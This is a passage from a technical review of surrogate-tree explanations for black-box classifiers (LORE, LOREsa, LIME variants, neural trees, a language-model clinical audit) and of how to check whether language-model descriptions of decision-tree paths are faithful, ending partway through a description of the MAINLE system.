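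LORE's developers responded to this problem with LOREsa, which merges five trees into one. In 2022 they tested it with four kinds of black box on ten tabular datasets and one dataset each of images, texts and records with several labels. On average, LOREsa matched LORE's fidelity, gave shorter factual rules and was more stable. Only SHAP and MAPLE, another method that scores features, were more stable than LOREsa, and both gave more complex explanations. Merging the trees took 316 ± 186 seconds per explanation, compared with 285 ± 180 seconds for training a new tree on the five trees' predictions.

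The developers measured stability in two ways, by comparing a case with its five nearest neighbours and by explaining the same case five times. Both measures record only which features an explanation uses and, like the 2018 score, leave out thresholds. Averaging several trees should make the thresholds more stable too, but these measures can't show whether it does.

For counterfactuals, the developers compared LOREsa with two methods that search directly for a changed case. Brute-force search found the closest counterfactuals, and LOREsa's were almost as close. Stochastic optimisation needed more changes per case but offered more alternatives. LOREsa ranked first or second on both measures of plausibility (whether a changed case resembles real ones). When the developers prohibited changes to features such as age and race, LOREsa found fewer counterfactual rules, and those rules required more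 changes, though still fewer than stochastic optimisation did.

None of the measures in this comparison replaces the 2018 c-hit. The cases that LOREsa returns always work because it has already checked them with the black box, but the comparison does not show how often the underlying rules fail.

### Trees, linear formulas and neural trees

LIME's usual surrogate is a linear formula that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it can't represent features that partly duplicate each other. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives an example. An image classifier gave a photo an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. LIME divided the photo into 11 patches and gave the two most important ones scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first of these visible, the probability was still 77%. Uncovering the second raised it by 4 percentage points, although its score suggests a rise of about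 30. A tree can represent this overlap by testing the second patch only in images where the first is covered.

Sokol and Flach use surrogate trees that predict probabilities, and guarantee that these trees have perfect fidelity under certain conditions. When a photo is divided into eleven patches, each either visible or covered, there are only 2^11, or 2,048, possible versions of it, so a large enough tree can match the classifier on all of them. A feature such as income has too many possible values to list in this way.

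Results on tabular data are mixed. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (2022) compares a decision tree with a linear formula as the surrogate on three medical datasets. The linear formula scored slightly higher, for example 0.93 to 0.92 and 0.794 to 0.789. The paper suggests this was probably because it used a simple version of the tree.

The differences are much larger in the comparison by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. Their black box is a neural network with four hidden layers, and they measure fidelity with R-squared:

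R² = 1 − (sum of the surrogate's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the black box's outputs and their average)

A perfect surrogate has an R-squared of 1, and one that always gives the average output has an R-squared of 0. These scores can't be compared with LORE's F1 scores because R-squared is calculated from numerical outputs instead of classes.

| Dataset | Linear formula | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
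|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 ± 0.085 | 0.686 ± 0.049 | 0.785 ± 0.031 |
| Iris | 0.554 ± 0.150 | 0.777 ± 0.037 | 0.860 ± 0.021 |
| Wine | 0.321 ± 0.133 | 0.395 ± 0.183 | 0.518 ± 0.131 |
| Digits | 0.243 ± 0.141 | 0.440 ± 0.076 | 0.577 ± 0.106 |
| Covtype | 0.362 ± 0.052 | 0.556 ± 0.110 | 0.632 ± 0.067 |
| California Housing | 0.297 ± 0.148 | 0.890 ± 0.022 | 0.960 ± 0.014 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 ± 0.012 | 0.562 ± 0.124 | 0.920 ± 0.035 |
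| Ames Housing | 0.865 ± 0.030 | 0.506 ± 0.062 | 0.713 ± 0.054 |

The ordinary tree beats the linear formula on six of the eight datasets. On Diabetes, however, it leaves 44% of the variation in the network's output unexplained, compared with 11% for the linear formula and 8% for the neural tree. On Ames Housing, the linear formula beats both trees.

A likely reason is that an ordinary tree gives every case in a leaf the same value, so it approximates a slope with steps. If the black box's output rises evenly with one feature, four equal steps capture about 94% of the variation. If it rises equally with four independent features, a tree with four leaves can capture only about 38%, because it can split on just two of them. A linear formula with four weights captures all of it. The high linear scores on Diabetes and Ames Housing suggest that the network is close to linear around those cases.

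The neural tree starts as an ordinary tree and replaces each hard split with a gradual one. An ordinary split on feature x at threshold a gives −1 or 1. The gradual split gives tanh(γ(x − a)), which rises smoothly from −1 towards 1 as x increases, more sharply for larger γ. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos then fine-tune the whole tree to reduce its errors on the neighbourhood.

They argue that the neural tree is still interpretable because a user can trace a path through it and extract rules, but this seems too generous. They set γ to 1, so the result at a split starts out between −0.76 and 0.76 for a feature scaled from 0 to 1, and each case goes partly down both branches. A rule read from the main path omits what the other branches contribute, so it may follow the black box less closely than the full neural tree, which scored 0.920 on Diabetes.

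The comparison also includes stability over repeated runs, where 1 means that the features keep the same relative weights. The ordinary tree averaged at least 0.96 on every dataset, while the neural tree fell to 0.816 on Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos don't consider the neural tree inferior for this, because a more flexible surrogate can pick up different details in each run, but that doesn't help someone who receives only one explanation. The ordinary tree's high scores don't contradict the poor result on malware, since a tree's thresholds and paths can change while its feature weights stay the same.

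The weak result on Diabetes shows that a tree can be a poor local surrogate on data where a simple formula does well. It doesn't measure LORE's performance, because all of these surrogates learned from LIME's random neighbours.

### An audit with 128-term formulas

A language model can also write the surrogate itself. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, examine 32 classifiers trained on data from a large stroke trial. Eight had no planted flaw, and the other 24 were copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed effect of age. GPT-6 Astra examined each classifier three times without knowing which had flaws. It could write code that sent invented patients to the classifier, and it saw only the predictions.

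Its surrogates were formulas, not trees. Each formula adds up three kinds of terms: an input times a coefficient, a product of two inputs times a coefficient, and a "hinge", such as a coefficient times max(age − 70, 0), which is zero up to age 70 and then grows with each year. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted an analyst's formula with 42 terms.

They scored both on patients who joined the trial later and whose records were not used in the fitting, which is a stricter test than scoring a tree on its training neighbours. The language model's formulas had a mean R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for the analyst's, and fitted better on 28 of the 32 classifiers. Their average error was 0.126 in log-odds, the scale on which these classifiers add up risk, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's. For a patient whose risk is about 50%, these errors are about 3 and 5 percentage points. Neural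 networks were the hardest to imitate, with an R-squared of 0.941 for the language model's formulas and 0.925 for the analyst's.

The better fit came with much longer formulas. GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, ranging from 79 to 347 across runs. To find out how one more year of age changes a patient's risk, a reader has to add the coefficient for age, every age hinge the patient has passed, and every product that includes age. Unlike a decision tree, the formula has no path or short list of conditions to put into a sentence. Liu and Yang acknowledge that such a surrogate is "not an account that a clinician reads at a glance" and that a shorter one would be less faithful. The comparison also does not show that the language model writes better surrogates than the analyst at equal length, because the analyst's formula had only a third as many terms.

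GPT-6 Astra reported the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24, but they knew what kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the checkable ones failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the classifier.

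### What a high score can hide

A surrogate's fidelity score depends on which cases are sampled and how they are weighted, even when the black box stays the same. *ABLE* (2025) argues that many of LIME's random variations miss the critical parts of the decision boundary, so its surrogate may put the boundary in the wrong place. ABLE instead generates pairs of cases on opposite sides of the boundary and trains the surrogate on those. *GLIME* (2023) reports that LIME becomes more stable without the weights that favour close neighbours, and that other sampling methods give a higher R-squared.

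Published fidelity figures are hard to compare. The 2018 tests measured fidelity on each method's own neighbours, so the scores of 0.993 for LORE and 0.855 for the nearest test cases come from different sets of cases. A fairer comparison would score every surrogate on the same fresh cases near the applicant.

A high average can also hide a bad leaf. For example, a tree trained on 1,000 neighbours might have five leaves. Four hold 245 neighbours each and always agree with the black box, while the fifth holds 20 and disagrees on 12 of them. The tree's overall agreement is 98.8%, but an applicant who ends up in the fifth leaf gets a rule that agrees with the black box only 40% of the time. LORE uses l-fidelity and cl-fidelity for this reason, and the drop from 0.993 to 0.756 in the first table shows how much an overall score can hide.

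Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, show the fidelity of every leaf next to its rule. On a credit-risk dataset from FICO, a global tree of depth 6 agreed with one black box on 94.0% of cases and had 111 nodes. At depth 12, agreement reached 100% and the tree had 353 nodes. If every split has two branches, the number of rules rises from 56 to 177. The 100% agreement may not hold on new cases, because a tree that keeps splitting can always match the black box on its own training cases, and the paper describes no separate test cases.

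Even perfect agreement on fresh cases wouldn't show that the surrogate uses the same logic as the black box, as the two trees for the toy bank demonstrated. To test this, researchers need a black box whose logic they already know. LOREsa's developers built such classifiers from synthetic data and checked whether each explanation named the features that the classifier used. LOREsa did best with up to 16 features. With more, it was about level with LIME and SHAP on rule-based classifiers and slightly behind them on linear ones. This test is better evidence of shared logic than fidelity is, but it checks only the choice of features, so an explanation could pass with the wrong thresholds.

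In the stroke audit, the only planted flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed in all three runs was a reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder in a logistic regression. The language model's formulas had a mean R-squared of at least 0.962 for every logistic regression. They therefore followed the flawed classifier closely, but the accompanying list of problems left out the flaw.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin rejects this approach for high-stakes decisions. Her 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box. If it were, it would be a readable model that could replace the black box. An imperfect explanation is wrong about some cases, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate,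 and concludes that developers should train a readable model in the first place.

The stroke data support Rudin on accuracy. Liu and Yang report the C statistic, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. The logistic regressions scored 0.794 for both outcomes. The gradient-boosted trees scored 0.792, and the neural networks 0.791 and 0.789. A hospital that chose a neural network here would have gained no accuracy and got the model that was hardest to imitate. This is only one dataset, and the logistic regressions had curves and interactions that take some effort to read, but Rudin's claim is about exactly this kind of task.

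LOREsa's developers reply that readable models are promising but still in their infancy, while organisations already use opaque ones. The claim about infancy is weak for tabular data, since logistic regression and decision trees are decades old. Their point about existing use is stronger. Liu and Yang point out that a commercial clinical model is often available only through an interface that returns predictions. A hospital that has bought such a model can't retrain it, and neither can a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer. Without a surrogate, they may have no explanation, and they can at least check the surrogate's explanations by querying the model further.

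This reply applies only to outsiders. A bank that trains its own classifier can choose a readable one. Its customers can only query the classifier, but that doesn't give the bank a reason to choose a black box.

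## What a tree's path logically says

Checking a text against a tree needs no queries to the black box, but it takes care because one path can have several correct descriptions and some natural-sounding summaries are false.

Serafim, Crescenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Capabilities to Explain Decision Trees*, print a tree small enough to work through completely. They trained it on the iris dataset, which gives petal and sepal measurements for flowers of three species. The tree is a classifier in its own right and doesn't imitate a black box, but its paths work like those of a surrogate. It has four splits and five leaves:

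| Leaf | Split conditions on the path (petal measurements in cm) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A | length 2.45 or less | setosa |
| B | length above 2.45, width 1.55 or less, length 4.95 or less | versicolor |
| C | length above 2.45, width 1.55 or less, length above 4.95 | virginica |
| D | length above 2.45, width above 1.55, width 1.70 or less | versicolor |
| E | length above 2.45, width above 1.55, width above 1.70 | virginica |

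### Three conditions that reduce to two

Serafim and colleagues explain the classification of a flower with a petal length of 6.3 and a petal width of 1.8. It meets all three conditions for leaf E, so the tree predicts virginica. The condition "width above 1.55" is redundant, because every width above 1.70 is also above 1.55. The factual rule is therefore "if length is above 2.45 and width is above 1.70, then virginica."

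Dropping the other width condition would be a mistake, because "length above 2.45 and width above 1.55" also covers a flower with a width of 1.6, which the tree classifies as versicolor.

The rule can't be shortened. A flower with the same width but a length of 2 would be setosa, and one with the same length but a width of 1.6 would be versicolor. A complete explanation needs both petal measurements but not the sepal measurements, which the tree never tests.

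### Why "high" and "low" don't work

The whole tree fits into a grid:

| | Width 1.55 or less | Width above 1.55, up to 1.70 | Width above 1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 2.45 or less | setosa | setosa | setosa |
| Length above 2.45, up to 4.95 | versicolor | versicolor | virginica |
| Length above 4.95 | virginica | versicolor | virginica |

The flower is in the bottom right-hand cell. If its length stays at 6.3 cm and its width shrinks, the prediction changes to versicolor at 1.70 cm and back to virginica at 1.55 cm. The counterfactual rule for versicolor at this length is therefore a width above 1.55 cm and at most 1.70 cm, a range of only 0.15 cm.

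Serafim and colleagues make this mistake when they say that the flower would be versicolor if its petal width were below 1.55. The flower has a length of 6.3, and at that length the tree predicts virginica for widths below 1.55. Their remark would be correct for another flower in the same paper, which has a length of 4.3 and a width of 2.9, because the tree would predict versicolor for that flower at any width of 1.70 or less.

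Both flowers reach leaf E by the same path and have the same factual rule, yet the same "what if" claim is true of one and false of the other. Checking such a claim therefore requires the whole tree and the flower's values, not just the path. A tree computes confidence for each leaf, so the two flowers should also have the same confidence score. The paper gives 97.06% for the first and 57.81% for the second, so at least one of these figures can't come from the printed tree.

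The grid also shows why it is misleading to call the flower's petal width "high", as the language model in the paper did when asked to use such words. The description is true, but it suggests that a low width would give a different species. The class changes twice along the bottom row, so wording with only two levels cannot describe these changes. "High" is also misleading for length, because leaf E requires only a length above 2.45. A length of 3 is enough, even though the tree has another length threshold at 4.95.

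Bands like this also occur outside flower data. *ReasonX* gives the example of a cup of water in a room at −10°C with a heater. The water is liquid if the heater adds more than 10 degrees but less than 110, so "more heating makes it liquid" is true at first and then false.

A writer can also easily lose the band when shortening a counterfactual rule. The flower fails only one split condition on the path to leaf D, "width 1.70 or less". If the text mentions only that condition, a reader will wrongly think a width of 1.5 gives versicolor. Merging the two width conditions into one range before shortening, as LORE does for its factual rules, keeps the lower limit.

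### Minimal sufficient reasons

In the iris path, one condition on width makes another redundant. A path can also contain whole features that make no difference to the prediction, and these are harder to spot because finding them means looking at the rest of the tree. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give an exact definition. Suppose the tree gives class c to a case v, and write κ(x) for the class it gives to any case x. A set of features X is sufficient if

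for every case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in X, then κ(x) = c

A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the class, whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. It explains why the instance received its class. For the iris flower, it consists of petal length and petal width.

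A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not another class?" It is a minimal set of features such that changing only their values can change the class. The iris flower has two, length alone and width alone. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive explanation would be free to vary, and the class could change. So if a text says that changing only the width could change the prediction, a complete answer to "why virginica?" has to mention width.

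To find a sufficient reason, Izza and colleagues start with the features on the path and try to drop them one by one. For each feature, the algorithm does the following:

1. Let the feature take any value, while keeping the remaining features in the set fixed.
2. Look for a leaf with a different class that some such case could reach.
3. If there is one, keep the feature. If there isn't, drop it for good.

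The running time grows polynomially with the size of the tree, so it is negligible for a small surrogate. A case may have more than one minimal sufficient reason, so the one the algorithm finds can depend on the order in which it tries the features.

Izza and colleagues apply this to a published tree that diagnoses meningococcal disease, the most severe form of meningitis, without invasive tests. One path to a positive diagnosis tests five features: age, petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), stiff neck, vomiting and zone. Only age and zone matter, because if the patient is over five and the zone is 0, the tree predicts the disease whatever the other three values are.

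This is an alarming thing to learn about a diagnostic tree, because neither remaining feature is a symptom. A text that listed all five conditions would be accurate about the path, but it would give the impression that the tree had weighed the patient's symptoms. The shorter explanation exposes the problem. (Izza and colleagues put the redundancy in this example at 77.8%, but they count all nine features in the tree. Three of the five on the path is 60%.)

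Redundancy can be much worse than this. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs, and an applicant has only one, a missed payment. A tree has to test the signs one after another. If it tests for missed payments last, the applicant's path has ten conditions, nine of which state that a sign is absent. A text that copied the path would list nine points in the applicant's favour among the reasons for the refusal, although the missed payment alone was enough. Izza and colleagues use this type of function to prove that a path on m features can be m times as long as its shortest explanation, even in the smallest possible tree. They also prove that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundant features.

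Redundancy is also common in practice. On the Compas data, a tool that searches for the best small tree produced one with five paths. For three of them, a third of the features on the path were redundant. In a published tree for coronary artery disease, Izza and colleagues found by hand that at least 10 of the 19 tests on one of the longest paths were redundant. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, call the problem "ubiquitous" and conclude that decision trees themselves need explaining.

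Very small trees can have no redundant features. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), by Izza and colleagues, reports one with three paths, which contradicts their later claim that trees from well-known tools show redundancy "without exception". A local tree with about five levels, like LORE's, is deep enough to contain many redundant features.

### Different trees, same predictions

The redundant width condition in the iris path comes from the order of the tests. Another tree could first test whether length is above 2.45, then whether width is above 1.70. If a flower fails the second test, the tree tests whether width is above 1.55, and if that fails too, whether length is above 4.95. This tree has the same number of splits and produces exactly the same grid. But the flower now reaches virginica after two tests, neither of them redundant, so "The tree checked whether the width was above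 1.55" is true only of the printed tree.

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, study this problem, which the toy bank's salary-first and species-first trees also illustrate. They call two trees predictively equivalent if they give every case the same class. To remove the differences that come only from the order of the tests, they join all the paths to a class with "or" and simplify the result with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for shortening logical formulas. They prove that two trees are predictively equivalent if and only if they end up with the same simplified form. Their proofs cover two classes, so for the iris trees the classes would be "virginica" and "not virginica". Both trees then reduce to the same statement:

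virginica = (length above 2.45 and width above 1.70) or (length above 4.95 and width 1.55 or less)

Finding the shortest formula can take a very long time for large trees, but McTavish and colleagues expect it to be efficient for trees with few leaves.

One study measured how common equivalent trees are by listing all the small trees that performed almost as well as the best one on each dataset. For Compas, this gave an average of 12,785 trees but only 2,135 different functions, or about six trees per function. For a dataset on whether people would accept a coupon, the averages were 666 trees and 55 functions, or about twelve trees per function. A tree-building algorithm returns one of these trees more or less arbitrarily.

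Which feature comes first depends on that arbitrary choice, as in the toy bank example, and so do some measures of importance. McTavish and colleagues show that Gini importance, which scores features by how much their splits reduce impurity, ranks the features differently in equivalent trees. A high score in the surrogate tree is therefore no evidence that a feature matters most to the black box.

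The order of tests can also stop a tree from making a prediction when it has enough information to make one. If an ogre applies to the toy bank without stating a salary, the salary-first tree can't get past its first test, while the species-first tree returns a refusal immediately. The simplified form of either tree returns a refusal. McTavish and colleagues prove that the simplified form makes a prediction whenever the known values are enough to determine one.

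This may also cause some of the instability in local explanations. Suppose the black box refuses anyone with either of two warning signs, and an applicant has both. One run of LORE might produce a tree that tests the first sign at the root, and another run might produce one that tests the second. The two factual rules would have no feature in common and score 0 on the Jaccard measure of stability, even if the trees made the same prediction for every input.

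### Answering questions with a constraint solver

*ReasonX* can answer factual and contrastive questions about a tree. It turns each path into a list of linear constraints, such as "length > 2.45", and adds constraints that describe the case. A solver discards every path whose constraints can't all be true at once. For a factual question about a fully described case, the path that remains is the one the case follows. For a contrastive question, the user adds a second, imaginary case, specifies its class and states how it must relate to the first.

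For the iris flower, a user could ask for a versicolor flower with the same length. (The tool's demonstrations have two classes, but its developers call the extension to more classes straightforward.) Two paths lead to versicolor. The path to leaf B requires a length of at most 4.95, which contradicts 6.3, so the solver discards it. The path to leaf D leaves:

length = 6.3, 1.55 < width ≤ 1.70

This is the complete band. If the user also asks for the closest versicolor flower, the answer is a width of 1.70.

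One of the tool's demonstrations has a similar result. The case has values of 1100 and 661 for two artificial features. With the second feature held fixed, the solver finds the other class only where the first is above 466 and at most 1004. With the first held fixed, it returns "No answer", which means that changing the second feature alone won't give the other class with the required confidence. This is useful to a reader, but a language model given only the factual path can't derive it.

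Users can also add background knowledge. The length condition in the iris rule is there only to exclude setosa flowers with petals more than 1.70 cm wide. A botanist might know that the petals of these species are never more than half as wide as they are long. A petal more than 1.70 cm wide would then have to be more than 3.4 cm long, so width alone would be enough to classify the flower as virginica. Without such knowledge, a logical analysis has to allow for every combination of values, including those that no real flower has.

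*ReasonX* merges redundant conditions on the same feature, reducing "x > 0 and x > 5" to "x > 5", but it doesn't look for minimal sufficient reasons. For the meningitis path, its factual rule would still include all five features. Its developers give several arguments for this choice, including that a case can have more than one minimal sufficient reason and that finding one is generally intractable. The second argument is weak for the trees discussed here, because Izza and colleagues' algorithm is fast for any tree that tests one feature at a time, as LORE's trees do. *ReasonX* also accepts tests on sums of features, however.

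Finding the shortest of the minimal reasons is harder, but may still be manageable. Vidal and Ferry report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) that solvers for one common class of optimisation problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2024) describes a more general approach, a formal language in which users can ask many kinds of questions about a tree and specify what the best answer should optimise.

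### A checklist for text faithfulness

These results give five checks for a text about a decision tree. The table applies them to the iris flower, with invented sentences that fail.

| Check | What is true of the flower | A sentence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No necessary condition is missing | Both petal length and petal width matter | "It is virginica simply because its petals are wide." |
| No condition is invented | The tree ignores the sepals | "Its long sepals also point to virginica." |
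| Directions and thresholds are right | Length is above 2.45 and width is above 1.70 | "Any flower this long with a width above 1.55 is virginica." |
| The outcome is right | The tree predicts virginica | "The tree classifies it as versicolor." |
| "What if" answers are right | At this length, versicolor needs a width above 1.55 and up to 1.70 | "With a narrower petal, it would be versicolor." |

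The first check should test whether the conditions in the text are enough to determine the class. A program can find every leaf that a case satisfying those conditions could reach, and check that all of these leaves have the stated class. Requiring every condition on the path would penalise better explanations, because a text loses nothing by leaving out "width above 1.55" or by explaining the meningitis diagnosis by age and zone alone.

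The same test detects a wrong connective. The explanation "Virginica, because the length is above 2.45 or the width is above 1.70" fails because a flower with a length of 3 and a width of 1 satisfies the condition but ends at leaf B.

A step-by-step account of the path has to meet a stricter standard, because it is supposed to show which tests the tree applied and in what order. If it skips the test at 1.55, it describes the procedure incorrectly, even though the remaining conditions still guarantee that the tree predicts virginica. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a sentence describes the tree's procedure or only its predictions before marking the sentence right or wrong.

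Vague words cause a different problem. "The width is high" passes if "high" means above 1.70 and fails if it means above 1.55. A program can't check the sentence until someone assigns a number to "high", and readers may each choose a different one. *ReasonX* trains two trees on different halves of the Adult data to imitate a classifier before and after retraining. For one person, a capital gain of 5,100 would change the prediction to an income above 50K in the first tree but not in the second, where the threshold is 5,119. "You would need a higher capital gain" would be true of both trees, so readers couldn't learn about this difference from it.

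### Choosing between true descriptions

A text can pass all five checks and still not be the one its reader needs. For the iris flower, changing the width to 1.65 would give versicolor, and changing the length to 2 would give setosa. Both statements are true, and both involve changing one feature. A reader who wants to tell virginica from versicolor needs the first, but there is no logical reason to prefer it.

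A classification can also have more than one "why" answer. The path to leaf D classifies a flower with a length of 4 and a width of 1.6 as versicolor because its length is above 2.45 and its width is above 1.55 and at most 1.70. Another valid answer is that its length is above 2.45 and at most 4.95 and its width is at most 1.70. Both answers guarantee the class, and neither can be shortened without losing that guarantee. The second doesn't match any single path, but it may be easier to use because it has no lower limit on width.

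Izza and colleagues largely equate interpretability with short explanations. They argue that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. This is plausible, but their experiments measure the length of explanations, not how doctors respond to them. A doctor who knows that a patient has a stiff neck may well ask whether the tree used this information. Saying that the tree tested for a stiff neck but the result made no difference would answer the question, although it would make the explanation longer than the minimal reason.

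## How language models are given a tree to describe

The first systems described trees without a language model. They used templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for the details of each case. Later systems put the tree into a language model's prompt, with instructions on how to write about it.

### Templates

In *Generación Automática de Explicaciones en Lenguaje Natural para Árboles de Decisión de Clasificación*, López-Trigo, Alonso and Bugarín (2018) wrote English templates for trees with numerical features. One template produces sentences such as "Beer is type Porter because its strength is standard and its color is brown." The program takes the class from the leaf and the features from the path, and looks up a predefined word, such as "brown", for each value.

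Another template covers values close to a threshold. If a value is within 5%, the program also explores the branch on the other side and mentions the class it finds there. The beer tree has a colour threshold of 30.45, so the description of a beer with a colour between about 29.0 and 32.1 includes an extra sentence about the alternative.

Fixed wording is predictable, but two fixed sentences can conflict. The porter's explanation calls stout "just as likely" and then says it "will be an exception". The first phrase depends on how close the beer is to the threshold, and the second on how rarely the tree confuses the two styles overall (2% of cases). A reader who doesn't know this can't tell which phrase to believe.

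A template also repeats any error in its input. One of the printed explanations labels an iris with petals 4.1 cm long and 1.3 cm wide as virginica. The iris tree from the previous section would classify this flower as versicolor, so the program probably had the two class names swapped.

The web service *ExpliClas* generates explanations like these for three kinds of decision tree and adds graphics. It also describes each tree as a whole, including its accuracy and the classes it confuses. *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees* adds counterfactual explanations, again without a language model.

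In these systems, the tree is the classifier. In *Explainable AI Beer Style Classifier*, Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues instead pair a tree with a black box, a random forest that decides each beer's style. If the tree gives the same style, the program describes the tree's path. If it doesn't, the program tells the user that it can't explain the decision, which happened for 1.5% of beers. The tree isn't a true surrogate, because it apparently learned from the beers' real styles. But the check, like the one in LOREsa, prevents the program from explaining a class that the black box didn't choose.

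Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, trained a surrogate decision tree to imitate the control software of autonomous underwater vehicles, whose operators often can't tell why a vehicle has changed its behaviour. A program reduces the tree's path to a behaviour, a cause and a time, such as "obstacle avoidance, obstacle found" plus a timestamp, and the explanatory sentence is built from only these three items.

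In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) trained a tree with at most eight levels and 15 leaves on 5,056 records of simulated missions. The tree used five facts about a vehicle to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle was showing. It was right 89.8% of the time in simulation, about the same as a neural network (89.9%), and 99% of the time in a trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston. A program with hand-written grammar rules produced the sentences.

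The researchers include one false explanation, which was caused by the surrogate. A vehicle had already started a survey, but the tree predicted another behaviour because of the feature that records the vehicle's type of progress. The program used Shapley values, the scores that SHAP calculates, to choose which causes to mention, and these scores attributed the prediction only to the vehicle's current objective. An operator who relied on them wouldn't have learned which feature caused the mistake.

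### A prompt for network alerts

In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the template with a language model. Their tree classifies network traffic as benign or a threat itself, rather than approximating a black box. They limited it to four levels, and it was 98.7% accurate on test data.

For comparison, they also wrote a template that produces one sentence for each node on the path. They object that its sentences still assume some knowledge of decision trees and that a template can't explain why a feature matters. Their prompt for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, therefore contains more than the path:

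1. A description of the task and of each feature.
2. The whole tree as text.
3. A sentence for each node on the path, with the feature, the threshold, the value in this case, and how the training cases at that node were split between the classes.
4. The predicted class, with emphasis.
5. An instruction to describe in simple terms why the tree reached this conclusion.

The descriptions explain technical features such as ports and TCP flags. The model doesn't have to trace the case through the tree, because code has already done so and the sentences about the path describe the route. Because the class is also stated, the model has to explain the result but not produce it.

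Ziems and colleagues also suggest marking the nodes with the highest information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the class. The model can then concentrate on the important steps of a long path. But the most informative test isn't always the one that determines the class. For the virginica flower discussed earlier, the iris tree's test at a width of 1.55 is redundant, although it separates many more flowers than the decisive test at 1.70.

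The model is also supposed to add background knowledge, which can't come from the tree. Ziems and colleagues give an example explanation in which virginica tends to have longer and wider petals and sepals than the other two species. This is wrong about sepal width, because setosa has the widest sepals on average in the iris data. Comparing the text with the tree can show that the model added a claim like this, but not whether it is true.

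In early tests, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA wrote relatively poor explanations, so the paper reports results only for GPT-4. GPT-4's results also got worse as the tree became deeper and the prompt longer.

### A prompt for any tree

Serafim and colleagues adapted this design in 2024 for any classification task and dropped the request for background knowledge. They used GPT-3.5, without extra training, and sent everything as one ordinary message. The prompt for the iris tree has seven parts:

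| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Feature names | Length and width of petals and sepals | Link the flower's values to the tree's tests |
| Class names | Setosa, versicolor, virginica | Give names to the tree's numbered classes |
| Tree | 13 lines of indented text | Supply every split condition and leaf |
| Demonstration | Another flower, with an explanation written by the researchers | Set the style of the answer |
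| Case | The flower's four measurements | Identify what the model has to explain |
| Instructions | Mention all relevant features and no unused ones, avoid numbers, jargon and tree mechanics, and prefer words such as "high" and "low" | Keep the answer complete and simple |
| Question | Why the tree chose virginica with 97.06% confidence | Fix the outcome |

The tree text comes from scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. It begins like this:

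```
|--- petal length (cm) <= 2.45
|   |--- class: 0
|--- petal length (cm) > 2.45
```

Indentation shows which tests depend on which. The leaves have only numbers, and the prompt has no key matching those numbers to class names. The model has to infer that "class: 0" is the first name in the list and "class: 2" the third. Writing the names at the leaves would remove this source of error.

The demonstration also breaks the instruction not to refer to how the tree works, because it mentions "following the decision tree path".

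Serafim and colleagues built up the prompt in stages. Without the demonstration and instructions, GPT-3.5 listed the tests one by one. With the demonstration, it wrote about "high" values but still included numbers. Adding the instructions removed the numbers. When Serafim and colleagues used a demonstration from López-Trigo and colleagues and deleted the last instruction, which bans numbers and jargon, the numbers came back. Serafim and colleagues conclude that the instructions influence the answer more than any other part of the prompt. This is plausible, but they show only one answer for each version.

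The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 a different textual version of the same tree and got almost the same answer. This doesn't show that the model reads both versions equally well, because an answer that only calls petal length and width "high" is so general that the model could produce it after misreading most of the thresholds. The prompt also doesn't make the model trace the path, since the question already gives the class. When the researchers put the wrong class in the question, GPT-3.5 explained that class without pointing out the error.

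### MAINLE: from any classifier to a conversation

Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues (2025), in *MAINLE*, connected language models to LORE, so the tree in the prompt can be a surrogate for any classifier of tabular data. MAINLE has four components, which its developers call agents. Each one passes its output to the next:

1. The Parser, a language model, talks to the user and collects the value of every feature and the class to explain. It asks for anything missing and puts the information into a fixed format.
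2. The Explainer, which is ordinary code, runs LOREsa and assembles the results.
3. The Translator, a language model, turns these into a raw explanation, usually a detailed, step-by-step account of the path.
4. The Simplifier, also a language model, rewrites the raw explanation for non-experts and answers follow-up questions.

The Explainer first queries the black box about the case and stops if the answer differs from the class the user gave. It then runs LOREsa, which the developers changed so that it returns the surrogate tree as well as the rules. After converting the tree to text, the Explainer passes on eight items:

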